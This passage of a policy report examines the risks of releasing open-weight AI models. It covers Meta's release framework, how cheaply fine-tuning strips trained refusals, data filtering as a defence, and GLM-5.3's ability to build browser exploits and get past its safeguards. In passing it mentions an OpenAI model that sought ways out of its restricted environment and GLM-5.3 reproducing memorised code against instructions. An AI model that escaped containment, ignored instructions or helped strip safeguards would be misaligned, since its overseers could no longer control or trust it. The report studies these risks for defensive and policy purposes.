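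The download counts also don't show when someone stops using a model. If downloads of Llama 2 fell to zero tomorrow, every existing copy could still be running. Nor do the counts show what people use the model for, which matters most when the concern is deliberate misuse.

### A rule for stopping the series

In February 2025, two months before Llama 4, Meta (2025) published its Frontier AI Framework, which set out when it would withhold a model or stop developing it. The framework covered catastrophes from cyberattacks and from chemical or biological weapons, and sorted models into three levels of risk. Meta would release moderate-risk models but keep high-risk ones, which give significant help towards a catastrophic attack, within a core research team until safeguards lowered the risk. It would stop developing a model at the critical level, where the model would "uniquely enable" such an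 attack and no safeguard could prevent this in the planned release.

This rule was basically right for an open series because it applied before release. Meta also promised to consider how it planned to release the model and how others might enhance its abilities.

The rule still gave Meta wide discretion. Meta wrote that the science of testing was not yet good enough to set definitive numerical limits, so senior managers would decide what counted as significant help. Even at the critical level, Meta could resume development if it found another remaining barrier between the attack and the catastrophe.

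The rule also counted only "net new" dangers, which excluded anything people could already do with existing tools, including earlier Llama models. The baseline could therefore rise with each release, as it can in assessments of marginal risk. The damage had to be immediate or impossible to remedy, so a slow harm such as years of insecure code would not have stopped the series.

Meta defined the three levels by what a new model could do, not by what people had done with previous ones. It did expect to understand risk better through outside experts' examination of its open models. But under these definitions, a serious crime committed with Llama 3 would not have stopped the release of Llama 4. Zuckerberg had written the year before that Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful examples emerged, but the framework did not specify how many examples, or how harmful, would require a change.

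Meta published no risk scores for Llama 4, so outsiders cannot judge how close the model came to a threshold. Llama 4 was the last in the series, and Meta initially hosted its next model family on its own servers.

### The four steps, release by release

The table follows one documented fault from each release. A fix counts as delivered to downloaded copies only if it reached people who kept the same weights.

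| Release and fault | Steps that worked for the next model | Steps that worked for downloaded copies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA: toxic text | All four, but only in the chat form of Llama 2 | Noticing. Meta published no repaired version |
| Llama 2: needless refusals | All four, in Llama 3 | Noticing and diagnosis. Users had to switch models or make their own fix |
| Llama 3: insecure code | Noticing and some diagnosis. The fault persisted in Llama 3.1 405B | Noticing and a partial fix, Code Shield, delivered only to those who installed it |
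| Llama 3.1 405B: obeying hidden instructions | Noticing. Meta published no result for Llama 4 that would show a fix | Noticing and a partial fix, Prompt Guard, delivered only to those who installed it |
| Llama 4: needless refusals | No later Llama to correct | Noticing and a partial fix, a suggested system prompt, delivered only to those who used it |

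## Whether safeguards can last without the developer

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer correct every copy, but it would have less need to if the copies could not cause serious harm. If a model contained no useful information about making biological weapons, and nobody could easily add it, it would hardly matter who had a copy, at least for that danger. The disagreement about open release therefore depends partly on tamper resistance, which is how well a safeguard built into a model survives deliberate changes to its weights.

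Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this difficult. Safe makers have the same problem, and rate their products by how many minutes a burglar with good tools would need to break in. A few minutes may be enough if a guard is on the way, but nobody interrupts a person who is modifying a downloaded model, so the difficulty alone has to deter them. It has to deter even the most capable attackers because, as Tse and colleagues point out, one person who succeeds can pass the modified copy on to many others.

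People can usually remove refusals added by training from downloaded weights at little cost. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five versions of a Llama 3 model that other researchers had hardened against tampering. For every model, at least one form of tampering made it far more willing to help with harmful requests while leaving its general ability largely intact. Researchers who propose such defences often report that they withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, each step being one small adjustment of the weights, but in tests by other people the best defences last only several hundred steps.

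These safeguards still help with people who aren't trying to remove them. For that reason, the extra safety training Meta gave Muse Spark Open may be worthwhile even if it lasts no better than other safeguards. But Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken them by accident.

### Leaving the danger out of the training data

A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025). (A different O'Brien co-wrote *Deployment corrections*.) They wanted models that knew little of the biology relevant to weapons but were otherwise normal.

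The researchers used a language model to draw up a list of telltale terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Their strong filter discarded every training document that contained two or more of these terms, about 8% of the total. In the final phase of training, a weaker version used a second program to reread the flagged documents and keep those that looked harmless. It removed about 5% of all documents in that phase, compared with about 9% for the strong filter. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

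The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on filtered or unfiltered data. They tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test that uses harmless questions as a proxy for weapons knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, so the team dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. In a harder version, where a model could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no loss of general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

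Next, the team tried to teach the models the missing subject with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 305 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models with defences added after training. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not add to the filtered models' knowledge of the subject, but it quickly disabled the added defences. This resistance is useful for a hospital that wants to adapt a model to its own notes without removing its safeguards.

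The main weakness is that filtered models can still use the missing information when someone supplies it. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers and gave the models the summary of the relevant paper with each question. The filtered models then answered well. A filtered model therefore lacks the information only until somebody gives it the right document, and AI agents can find documents by searching the web.

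One of the added defences, circuit breaking, did better on this test. It scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, so models failed to answer even when given the summary. Filtering and circuit breaking worked well together, but nothing the team tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents at the same time.

O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right paper could just read it. This is reassuring when the question has a one-line answer, but less so for a long project, where a capable model might combine information from hundreds of papers that a novice could not follow.

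### The price of undoing a filter

*Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms. The 305 million tokens used were about 1/1,800 of the models' original training text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the cost of one such run at about $50 in rented computing. They treat this as enough to reverse the safeguard if the attacker already has suitable text.

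The text may be the harder part to get. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble than the harmless substitute they used. This is an obstacle for the first group that tries, but it would not stop a second group if the first shared its collection or finished model.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, also ran a test with protein language models. These models learn from protein sequences instead of text, and biologists use them to predict how a change to a protein will affect it. The team trained models of 8 million to 3 billion weights on data that excluded all viral proteins. These models were worse than unfiltered ones at predicting viral proteins and about as good at predicting others. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored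 almost all the lost ability and cost less than $80 even for the largest model. Most of the relevant data is public, which would also reduce an attacker's cost of collecting it.

The cost rose with model size. It was three to six times higher for the largest model than for the second largest, which is about a fifth of the size. If the cost kept rising in proportion to size, undoing a filter on a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B would cost between about $6,000 and $11,000. This is a crude extrapolation from one kind of model to another, but it suggests that size would deter hobbyists more than organised groups.

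Other results from 2026 on larger models are more encouraging, though they mostly concern a different question. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual words and phrases from the training data while keeping the rest of each document. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents was much less effective, matching an ordinary model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing. Both methods worked better as models grew.

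In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in models of up to 5 billion weights. They also proposed getting a similar effect more cheaply by training the model so that knowledge of each dangerous subject collects in a separate module that the developer can remove. The developer could then host the complete model for trusted customers and publish the weights without the modules.

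But these two studies mainly show that filtering leaves bigger gaps in the knowledge of larger models. An attacker cares about how hard those gaps are to fill. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models were about ten times as resistant to fine-tuning as models that had learned the subject and then undergone "unlearning", which is meant to erase it. Roland and colleagues tested only a limited attacker, and they expect that an attacker with much more data or computing power could partly restore the missing ability.

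In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) focused on making relearning harder. They also used medicine as the stand-in and first filtered out medical documents. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in reverse on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. They measured how much medical text each model had to be trained on before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

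With filtering alone, a model of about a billion weights caught up after training on 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Adding the reverse steps raised this to 2.1 million tokens, about 20 times as much, which is still not a serious barrier. The advantage was only threefold in the smallest model tested, so the method seems to work better in larger models. It did little damage to general ability.

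Filtering withstood hundreds of millions of tokens of further training in one study and only 100,000 in another, but the tests differed. Glarou and Jaggi used smaller models and let the attacker choose the fastest training settings. They also set a different target, and a model can probably learn to predict medical prose sooner than to answer exam questions. The measured strength of a filter therefore depends heavily on who tests it and how. The 2026 results support the finding that filtering outlasts defences added later, but they weaken the case that a filter alone could stop a determined group.

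These experiments all used models far smaller than the ones that matter most. Muse Spark Open has more than 100 times as many weights as the *Deep Ignorance* models.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

If a safeguard might fail, the developer can estimate how dangerous the model would be without it. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, after Altman had postponed the release in July for more safety tests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers of recent open models had mostly measured how often the model refused unsafe requests. Those measurements describe the model as released, but an attacker can modify it.

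OpenAI's staff therefore simulated attacks on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models. They trained one version to stop refusing and others to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. They assumed the attacker would be a group with skilled engineers and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the two questions the company wanted to answer. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to what OpenAI calls High capability, which in biology means the model could give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

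The biology tests covered finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, working out why an experiment had failed, and practical know-how that scientists rarely write down. One set of questions dealt directly with the stages of creating a biological threat. SecureBio, a nonprofit, helped run four more tests. OpenAI compared the results with those of its closed model o3, which it had judged to be below High, and of three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

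The version of gpt-oss trained for biology beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the rest. On SecureBio's tests, it roughly matched o3 and scored about three to five points more than DeepSeek's model. It was generally the strongest open model, but on most tests an open model that people could already download came close to gpt-oss as released. OpenAI had not given the rival models the same hostile training, so OpenAI probably underestimated what they could do and overestimated what gpt-oss would add.

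OpenAI tested hacking ability with security puzzles and five simulated computer networks. Extra training made little difference, and o3 did as well or better throughout. Without hints, no model completed any of the network exercises.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High capability level in either area, even after this training. This finding and the model's small advance over existing open models supported the decision to release it. The reasoning suits an irreversible decision well, because if experts with a large budget cannot make a model dangerous, it matters much less that users can remove its refusals.

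The same study cast doubt on OpenAI's own filtering. OpenAI had cut several biology-related datasets by about half for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that cut. Casper and colleagues infer that whether filtering works may depend on the details. Thoroughness is probably one of them, since OpenAI left about half of that material in, while the *Deep Ignorance* filter removed nearly everything it flagged.

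### What a test cannot rule out

When a test attack fails, the developer learns only that those testers could not succeed with the methods they tried. O'Brien and colleagues say that tests like theirs give a lower bound on the worst case. Someone may later do more harm with the model than the testers managed, and testing cannot show how much more.

Wallace and colleagues list several ways an attacker might have produced a more dangerous gpt-oss, including collecting more and better training data, building more elaborate software around the model, and putting back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. An attacker could also let the model try each problem many times. The researchers estimated that it could solve 75% of the professional-level security puzzles with 367 attempts at each. They thought needing so many attempts might deter someone who had to stay unnoticed on a live system,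 but not a well-funded group working in private. It will deter fewer people as computing gets cheaper.

If a new method of attack appears after an open model is released, the developer can repeat its tests, but it can respond to a bad result only by warning people and changing the next release.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, telling Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Zhang wants developers to specify before testing which attackers they have in mind, including their skills, organisation, money and time. OpenAI partly did this when it described its imaginary attacker. For open weights, time is the hardest of these to specify, because an attacker may not take an interest for years and may use tools that do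 not exist yet.

The comparison with other models also goes out of date, because each open release raises the baseline. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to assess a model's absolute risk too. Tse and colleagues recommend stricter capability limits for open models than for hosted ones, since the developer cannot step in later. A stricter limit would leave some room for methods testers missed, though nobody knows how much is enough.

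### How the UK AI Security Institute ranks the defences

Soon after *Deep Ignorance* appeared, the UK AI Security Institute compared the available defences in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. It considered two especially important: curating the training data and auditing with full access, where testers can modify the model as an attacker would. A developer has to do both before it releases the weights.

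The institute had less confidence in safeguards added through later training, which people can undo quickly and cheaply. Users can easily switch off separate filters, but the institute thought filters were still worth supplying because they prevent accidents and stop unskilled misusers. It compared techniques for tracing a model's origin to fingerprinting, which is useful even though a careful criminal can avoid leaving prints. It suggested that developers respond to a harmful release by halting downloads and offering a safer replacement, so that the old model becomes obsolete sooner. It also listed staged release, identity checks on users, and keeping high-risk models closed as options.

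These rankings were the best guesses of the institute's technical staff. Some of them had worked on *Deep Ignorance*, so they were partly judging their own research. The staff expected further work might change the order, and wrote that no current method offers a hard guarantee.

### Which faults a lasting safeguard can address

Tamper-resistant safeguards help more with abilities that misusers want to keep than with the other two kinds of fault. Filtering training data suits dangers that depend on precise knowledge from a small share of documents, as much of the biology relevant to weapons does. Filtering can make a model harder to misuse, so some people will give up.

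Hacking is a harder case, because someone who writes secure software needs to know much of what an attacker knows. Casper and colleagues consider this an unsolved problem for filtering. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) likewise treats separating dangerous abilities from general intelligence as a research problem. The company has an interest in solving it because it publishes the weights of its own Inkling models.

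Filtering training data does little to correct defects that users want fixed. If a clinic's chatbot confuses pounds with kilograms, it needs better examples, and filtering only removes documents. The fix doesn't have to withstand tampering, because the clinic has no reason to undo it.

Lasting safeguards are least likely for harmful tendencies that nobody has noticed. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for knowledge but not for propensities, such as using toxic language or going along with harmful requests. Other researchers had filtered out toxic and harmful text, which made some of their models easier to manipulate. Similarly, the long-running model that OpenAI paused in 2026 looked for ways out of its restricted environment because it was persistent, and there was no obvious set of documents to remove that would have prevented this.

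Even where filtering works, the developer has to identify a danger before training begins. If people discover another after release, the developer can filter for it only by training a new model, and existing copies of the old one keep the dangerous ability. The developer may also not discover a mistake in the filter until the end of a long, expensive training run. Casper and colleagues add that nobody yet knows whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that a filter has classified as harmless.

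## Whether defences can be ready before open models catch up

Even when nobody can correct a released model or count on its safeguards to last, people can reduce the damage from misuse by protecting what someone might attack with it. A bank can close a security hole before a criminal uses a model to find it, and a company that makes DNA to order can refuse to supply part of a dangerous virus.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability without changing who has it. In one example, a criminal uses a model to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer to try to get into its files. The company can defend itself without any control over the model. It can make staff contact details harder to find, train people to spot such emails and let only a few employees open the most sensitive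 files. It can also plant false documents among the real ones, so that a successful thief learns less.

Bernardi and colleagues argue that restricting a capability gets harder as the capability becomes cheaper to develop. Training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million worth of computing in 2020, and two years later a company offered to match its performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing than GPT-3 did. A government that wanted to keep GPT-3's abilities out of the wrong hands would have had to supervise more developers every year. Bernardi and colleagues also see adaptation as a way to get the benefits of open release with less of the harm, as do Narayanan and Kapoor when they call for resilience.

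In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that defenders should prepare before dangerous abilities reach open models. These abilities have usually appeared first in a leading closed model and reached open models some months later. Toner calls this gap an adaptation buffer, because defenders can use it to prepare for what they know criminals will soon be able to do. They could help power companies and hospitals rework their security, build the newest models into defensive software, and plan how to recover from a large attack. Toner supports short delays to open releases, which lengthen the buffer, and better forecasting, which lets defenders start sooner.

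In this correction loop, someone notices the danger in a hosted model and delivers the fix to browsers, hospitals and DNA suppliers. This could make a series of open releases much safer, but it depends on a warning from somebody else's closed model. If an open model were the first to acquire a dangerous ability, there would be no buffer. Toner also limits the argument to misuse by people. Society has long experience of adapting to people misusing new tools, but none of adapting to machines more capable than we are.

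### How far behind open models are

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far open models lag behind the frontier in hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The best open model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

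In October the research group Epoch AI combined several hacking tests into one index and found that open-weight models lagged by six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. For general ability, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* gives a much shorter lag of about two to three and a half months, based on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

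The evidence conflicts on whether open models lag further behind closed ones in hacking than in general ability. Epoch AI's figures suggest that they do, since its *Open-weight models* puts the general lag at only four months in May. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the reverse for GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matches the model's hacking ability to that of a closed model from February 2026, and its overall ability to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

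The estimated lag seems to depend more on the choice of tests than on the subject. CAISI found GLM-5.2 to be six months behind in general ability, while yaroslavvb matched the same model to GPT-5.4 on the Artificial Analysis index and got a lag of 3.4 months.

Part of the difference may come from tests that developers have seen in advance. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months where the questions were public and eight to ten where they were private. Its authors suspect that developers of open models train towards the public tests or fail to keep the questions out of their training data. They also suggest that the private figure could be too high, because people who run private tests often use an outside company's copy of an open model to keep their questions secret, and some of these copies work slightly worse than they should.

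Estimates of the lag also depend on which closed models are included. Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public in April 2026, so measuring from Mythos gives a longer lag for open models than measuring from the first public model of similar strength. The buffer for defenders starts when they get access, which in this case was before the public did.

All these figures measure gaps that open models have already closed. Defenders need to know how long open models will take to match today's best closed model, and a past average may be a poor guide to that after a sudden jump. AISI warned that its own estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the large advances closed models had made in April.

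### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Chmura (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from commercial release. The model could build a complete, working attack on a piece of software by itself. AISI puts open models four to seven months behind closed ones, so an open model that could do the same would be expected between 7 August and 7 November. Epoch's narrower range gives 7 October to 7 November.

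The open model Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models at developing attacks when AISI and CAISI tested it in July, as reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Uren (2026) had therefore been premature in arguing in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open models had closed the gap with the leading closed ones. But the July result was reassuring for only a few weeks.

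On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which had practised finding security flaws in controlled environments as part of its training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Z.ai then published the weights, less than five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview and near the early end of AISI's range.

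Whether GLM-5.3 matched Mythos depends on the task. Anthropic ran both models on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On a second set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos at 6%, while Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 failed them all. The differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos are small enough to be due to chance.

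GLM-5.3 looks weaker on broader measures. Counting Epoch's lag back from the August release would put it level with the closed models of January or February, before Mythos. The security company Irregular tested it on 13 attacks that require many connected steps, and it completed three at least once. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open model, and that closed models had begun to make similar progress with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. So the ability that had worried Anthropic most reached an open model in under five months, even though that model was weaker overall. Defenders have to plan for when the first dangerous ability reaches open models, which may be well before those models catch up overall.

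Defenders did use the time. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to trusted organisations, which found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). But a flaw stays open after it is discovered until someone writes a fix and users install it, and installation turned out to be a weak point.

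Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes the code for a security fix some time before the update reaches users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 these fixes and asked it to work out what flaw each one repaired. The model used the fixes to build a web page that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited it with Firefox. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took no more than 48 hours and cost about $1,000 in computing.

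This result complicates the adaptation buffer, because every fix that defenders publish also shows attackers where to look. If Glasswing leads to thousands of fixes, publishing them carelessly could give attackers a hint with each one. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and then shipping them faster. Firefox and Chrome have moved to weekly updates, which may still be too slow against an attack that takes two days.

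The same study contains better news for defenders. Attacks on the latest versions of Firefox also needed a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. Similar attempts on Chrome failed despite around $100,000 in spending.

### The dispute over GLM-5.3

In Anthropic's analysis of GLM-5.3, published on 29 September, Fasano and colleagues argue that the model significantly increases what criminals can do. They report that in simulated tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Vonk describes another trial, in which an Anthropic researcher left GLM-5.3 working on a popular browser for a day with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that reads a visitor's files.

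Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in this argument. It sells access to closed models, and a strong model that anyone can download for free competes with them. It had also withheld Mythos at some cost to itself, and would look foolish if an equally capable model turned out to be harmless. Anthropic did acknowledge that GLM-5.3 could help defenders too.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop more open models. MIT Technology Review, summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), contrasted him with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who favours more caution. Nvidia also has a clear commercial interest, since it sells chips and any organisation that wants to run its own model has to buy or rent some. It sells to closed laboratories too, so it gains from the spread of AI in general and has little reason to want any kind of model restricted.

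The case for open models has support beyond Nvidia's claims. According to the same article, Hugging Face used an open model in July to analyse a break-in by OpenAI agents, because closed models' security filters blocked its questions about the attack. Defenders often have to ask the same questions as attackers, and a host that cannot tell them apart may refuse both. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's related argument that small security teams and the volunteers who maintain open-source software should also have advanced tools, since Mythos was available only to selected organisations.

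Outsiders have tested GLM-5.3, so readers don't have to choose between the companies' accounts. CAISI published an assessment on 17 September, 12 days before Anthropic's, and judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Irregular's result is consistent with that judgment, and the Firefox attacks closely resemble what Anthropic's researcher had seen.

One of Irregular's findings is a reason to discount some of the model's other scores. In a separate test, the company planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model was helped by its memory of the original code, which it could compare with the altered version. The model repeatedly reproduced memorised code even when told not to. It would have less of this help with new software. But GLM-5.3 is unlikely to have memorised the Firefox fixes, because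 Mozilla shipped them after the model came out.

The outside tests also support Anthropic on safeguards. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks, and Ament and colleagues met no refusals from any company hosting it, including Z.ai. Z.ai had said that it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring do not apply to anyone who runs a downloaded copy, and Vonk estimates that removing the trained refusals would cost about $1,200.

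There is much less evidence of actual harm. By 6 October, more than a month after the release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert made this point and thought it weakened the case for banning open models. It does weaken the case for an emergency ban. But a month is a short time for an attack to be planned, carried out and traced, and investigators would struggle to identify a model that ran on the attacker's own machine. Anthropic was right about what the model can do, but it is too early to say how much damage will follow.

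Z.ai tried to create a buffer of its own by delaying its release for two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how vetted security partners tested the model before the company released the weights. Two weeks is long enough to fix a few serious flaws, but too short for a hospital to replace old equipment. A longer delay would have helped only if other developers with similar models had also waited, because the buffer ends with the first capable open release, whoever makes it. The Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks a growing cyber threat to China's own interests might persuade the government to do so, but it had not done so by August.

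### How the danger of an old model changes

Suppose a criminal downloads GLM-5.3 in 2026 and keeps it for five years. Some of what the model can do will become useless as defenders repair the flaws it exploits. For example, the Firefox attacks from October 2026 will fail against any browser that has installed the later fixes.

How quickly this happens depends on who has to install the fix. A browser can update itself within days. Chmura expected attackers to concentrate on known but unpatched flaws, which are common in organisations that put off updates. The problem is worse for security cameras, door controls, and heating and ventilation systems in large buildings. An expert quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert* says that their owners seldom patch them and often do not know what they have. An old model could remain dangerous to such a building for as long as the equipment stays in use.

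Repairing known flaws also does not remove the model's ability to find new ones. Programmers write new software every day, and some of it will contain flaws that GLM-5.3 could find in 2031. To make the old model harmless, defenders would have to check new code with something at least as good before releasing it. This should get cheaper as models improve, and large software companies will probably do it routinely. Toner thinks stronger models can protect against weaker ones to some extent in some cases. That seems about right, because the protection depends on companies checking their code, which the maker of a cheap camera might not do.

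Biological hazards may hardly shrink over time. If a model can explain how to make a dangerous virus, the explanation will still be correct in five years, because human bodies can't be patched like software. The closest equivalent is a vaccine, which has to be invented, tested, manufactured and given to billions of people. It may also protect against only one virus, and an attacker can choose another.

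Defenders can do more about the steps between the explanation and the outbreak. Toner suggests screening orders for DNA and other key materials, stockpiling protective equipment, watching for new diseases and developing drugs that work against many viruses. If every supplier screened its orders, a novice with perfect instructions might still be unable to get the materials. These measures work equally well against all models, including ones nobody has built yet. But the danger returns if a supplier stops screening, whereas a repaired browser normally stays repaired.

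The biological buffer may also be further along than the one for hacking. Toner thought it had already begun for known diseases, since OpenAI had said its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now beat PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks and refused none of those it was given. Helping with a laboratory test is far from causing an epidemic, but defences take years to prepare, while open models trail closed ones by months.

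Meanwhile, the criminal's copy can become more useful without any change to its weights, most simply by working for longer. A study by Lyptus Research measured hacking ability by how long a task would take a human expert. GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of about 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. At the price AISI estimated for GLM-5.2, ten million tokens cost less than $5, so almost anyone could afford the larger budget.

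Better software around the model also helps. An agent needs a program that lets it run commands, remember what it has tried and recover from mistakes, and people keep improving these programs. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 in total on their Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment and running early trials. After that, each successful attack cost about $1,000. If criminals did the same work and shared the resulting tools, others could use the same weights at the lower price. Attackers could also give the old model new search tools, or fine-tune it on examples of successful attacks that did not exist when its developer tested it.

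Toner says one way the strategy could fail is if a new technique suddenly made models that everyone already has much better at hacking. There would then be no buffer, because the weights would have spread before anyone knew what the models could do. AISI made little effort to get the best possible performance out of the open models it tested, and says its results probably understate their abilities slightly. GLM-5.3 failed to break into Chrome in October 2026, but Ament and colleagues do not take this as strong evidence that it would fail with better instructions.

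## How much the ability to reverse a release is worth

Nobody can be sure how dangerous a released model will be in five years, so a developer would benefit from being able to withdraw it. Economists have studied the value of this kind of flexibility since the 1970s, mostly for forests, factories and oil wells.

### Why an open choice has value

Suppose a government can clear a forest for farmland this year or wait while biologists check whether its plants have medical uses. If it clears the forest now, it cannot get the original back. If it waits, it can keep the forest if the plants turn out to be valuable and clear it if they don't. Arrow and Fisher (1974) pointed out in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that simply comparing clearing the forest now with keeping it forever misses this advantage of waiting. Claude Henry published a similar argument the same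 year. The OECD chapter *Quasi-option value* defines the advantage as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in 1994. A company that builds a factory today gives up the chance to wait and see whether the price of its product falls, and they argued that this lost chance is part of the factory's cost. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that the two theories are formally equivalent. In both, waiting is valuable only if the decision-maker will learn something, so a developer that hosts a model for a year without studying how people use it gains little from the delay.

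None of these economists thought people should always avoid irreversible choices. Arrow and Fisher treated irreversibility as a cost to weigh against the benefits, and the size of that cost varies. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which irreversibility mattered much less than getting the ordinary costs and benefits right. But in a survey about improving a lake in Iowa, 158 people valued waiting a year to learn more at over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement.

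The case for waiting also depends on how people learn. If they can learn about an irreversible action only by taking it, the case for doing at least some of it is stronger. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, give the example of an oil company that may have to drill a well to find out whether there is any oil. They thought this was unusual for environmental damage, which scientists can generally study without causing it.

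Open weights fall somewhere between these cases. A developer can learn about ordinary faults by hosting a model, but it may not discover what other people can do with modified copies until it releases the weights. Publishing a small model first is the nearest equivalent to an exploratory well. This limits the possible damage, though the developer may learn little from it about how a large model would be used.

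### A worked example

This example uses invented figures. A developer has to decide whether to publish a model's weights now or host the model first. The example covers two periods of equal length, and every figure is a gain or loss compared with hosting the model throughout.

Opening the weights adds a benefit of 10 per period, because hospitals can run the model privately and researchers can study its internal states. But the model has a 10% chance of having a hidden fault, which would cause harm of 60 in each period that the weights are public.

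If the developer opens the weights now, it gets the benefit in both periods, for a total of 20. The expected harm from the fault is 10% of 60, or 6, in each period, for a total of 12. Opening now is therefore worth 20 − 12 = 8.

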